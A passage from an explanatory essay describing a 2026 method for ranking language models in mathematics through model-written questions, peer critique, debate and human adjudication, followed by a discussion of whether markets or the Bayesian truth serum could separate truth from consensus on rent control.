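Another approach counts an answer as correct until somebody shows that it's wrong. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, used this rule to rank eight language models in mathematics without an answer key:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. All the other models look for faults. If anyone shows that the question is badly posed or the author's answer is wrong, the question is dropped.
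3. The other models answer the questions that remain.
4. For each answer, the author of the question either accepts it or says exactly what is wrong with it. The fault can be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
5. The two models may debate the objection for up to five turns each, and the six models not involved then vote on it.
6. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide.

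The human judges decide only the disputed claim, such as whether a counterexample really refutes a step in a proof. They all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool, including language models. The exercise took them about 90 hours. It began with 352 questions and 2,464 answers. Each model contributed one question in each of 44 branches of mathematics.

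To rank the models, Marro and colleagues gave each one a strength and each question a difficulty, and estimated both from the results:

chance that an answer survives = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − strength))

A model whose strength equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding, and one that is 2 points stronger has about an 88% chance. Estimates from some questions correctly predicted 92.2% of results on others, compared with 64.6% for a method that ignored which model was answering.

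The ranking also agreed well with rankings from three mathematics competitions that do have answer keys, with rank correlations of 0.85 for AIME, 0.83 for BRUMO and 0.82 for HMMT (1 would mean the same order). But the sample was small, and the eight models ranged so widely, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, that any reasonable test should have put them in roughly the right order. The ranking also barely changed when weak models, including GPT-3.5, replaced the people, which is more informative.

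This worked because the models were better at finding errors than at avoiding them. Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in place of an answer key. They estimated that the eight models' answers were right between 16% and 99% of the time, while their critiques were right 88% to 96% of the time.

Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 160 contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was false. The contradiction rate was 14–18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. They may be right, but strong models trained on similar text may share their remaining mistakes, and two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

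A true answer is the safest answer if every error can be exposed by short evidence that a judge can check, such as a failed test or a false step. Marro and colleagues say that only some subjects fully meet this condition, but that these include many useful ones, such as algorithmic problem solving. They warn against using the method where the condition fails, and they leave policy analysis as an open question.

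### Truth and consensus on rent control

Suppose a city wants to use one of these methods to decide whether to adopt rent control. Marro's procedure would probably stop at the second step, because a critic could easily show that the question is ambiguous. The city could narrow the question to a specific cap and effect, but the remaining disputes would often be about what would have happened without the cap, and no short check can settle those.

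Srinivasan and colleagues intend their market for questions like the effects of policies, which are hard to verify even afterwards. But the people forecasting the effects of rent control would mostly have read the same studies. If those studies share a flaw, later forecasters don't bring the independent evidence that the proof requires, and the market may converge on a wrong answer with high confidence.

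An ordinary market could instead forecast something measurable, such as average rents in five years if the city adopts the cap and if it doesn't. Srinivasan and colleagues explain why this can also mislead. A market might correctly forecast more deaths if a government adopts a health measure, because governments adopt such measures when many people are dying. Similarly, a city may be more likely to cap rents when they are about to rise.

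Of these methods, the Bayesian truth serum seems best able to separate truth from consensus, because it can favour a minority answer. If a city surveyed residents about whether rent control tends to reduce the supply of housing, those who knew the research might also know that most people hadn't read it. Their answer could then win, as Canberra did, by being more common than respondents predicted. But this requires an informed minority, and it would fail if the experts shared an error.

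The same score can reward an opinion that isn't knowledge. Suppose 45% of residents want rent control, but people predict that only 30% will say so, perhaps because supporters rarely speak at public meetings. The information score for "yes" is ln(0.45 ÷ 0.30) = +0.41. The other 55% say "no", against a predicted 70%, so "no" scores −0.24. The city would learn that rent control has more support than people think, but not whether to adopt it.
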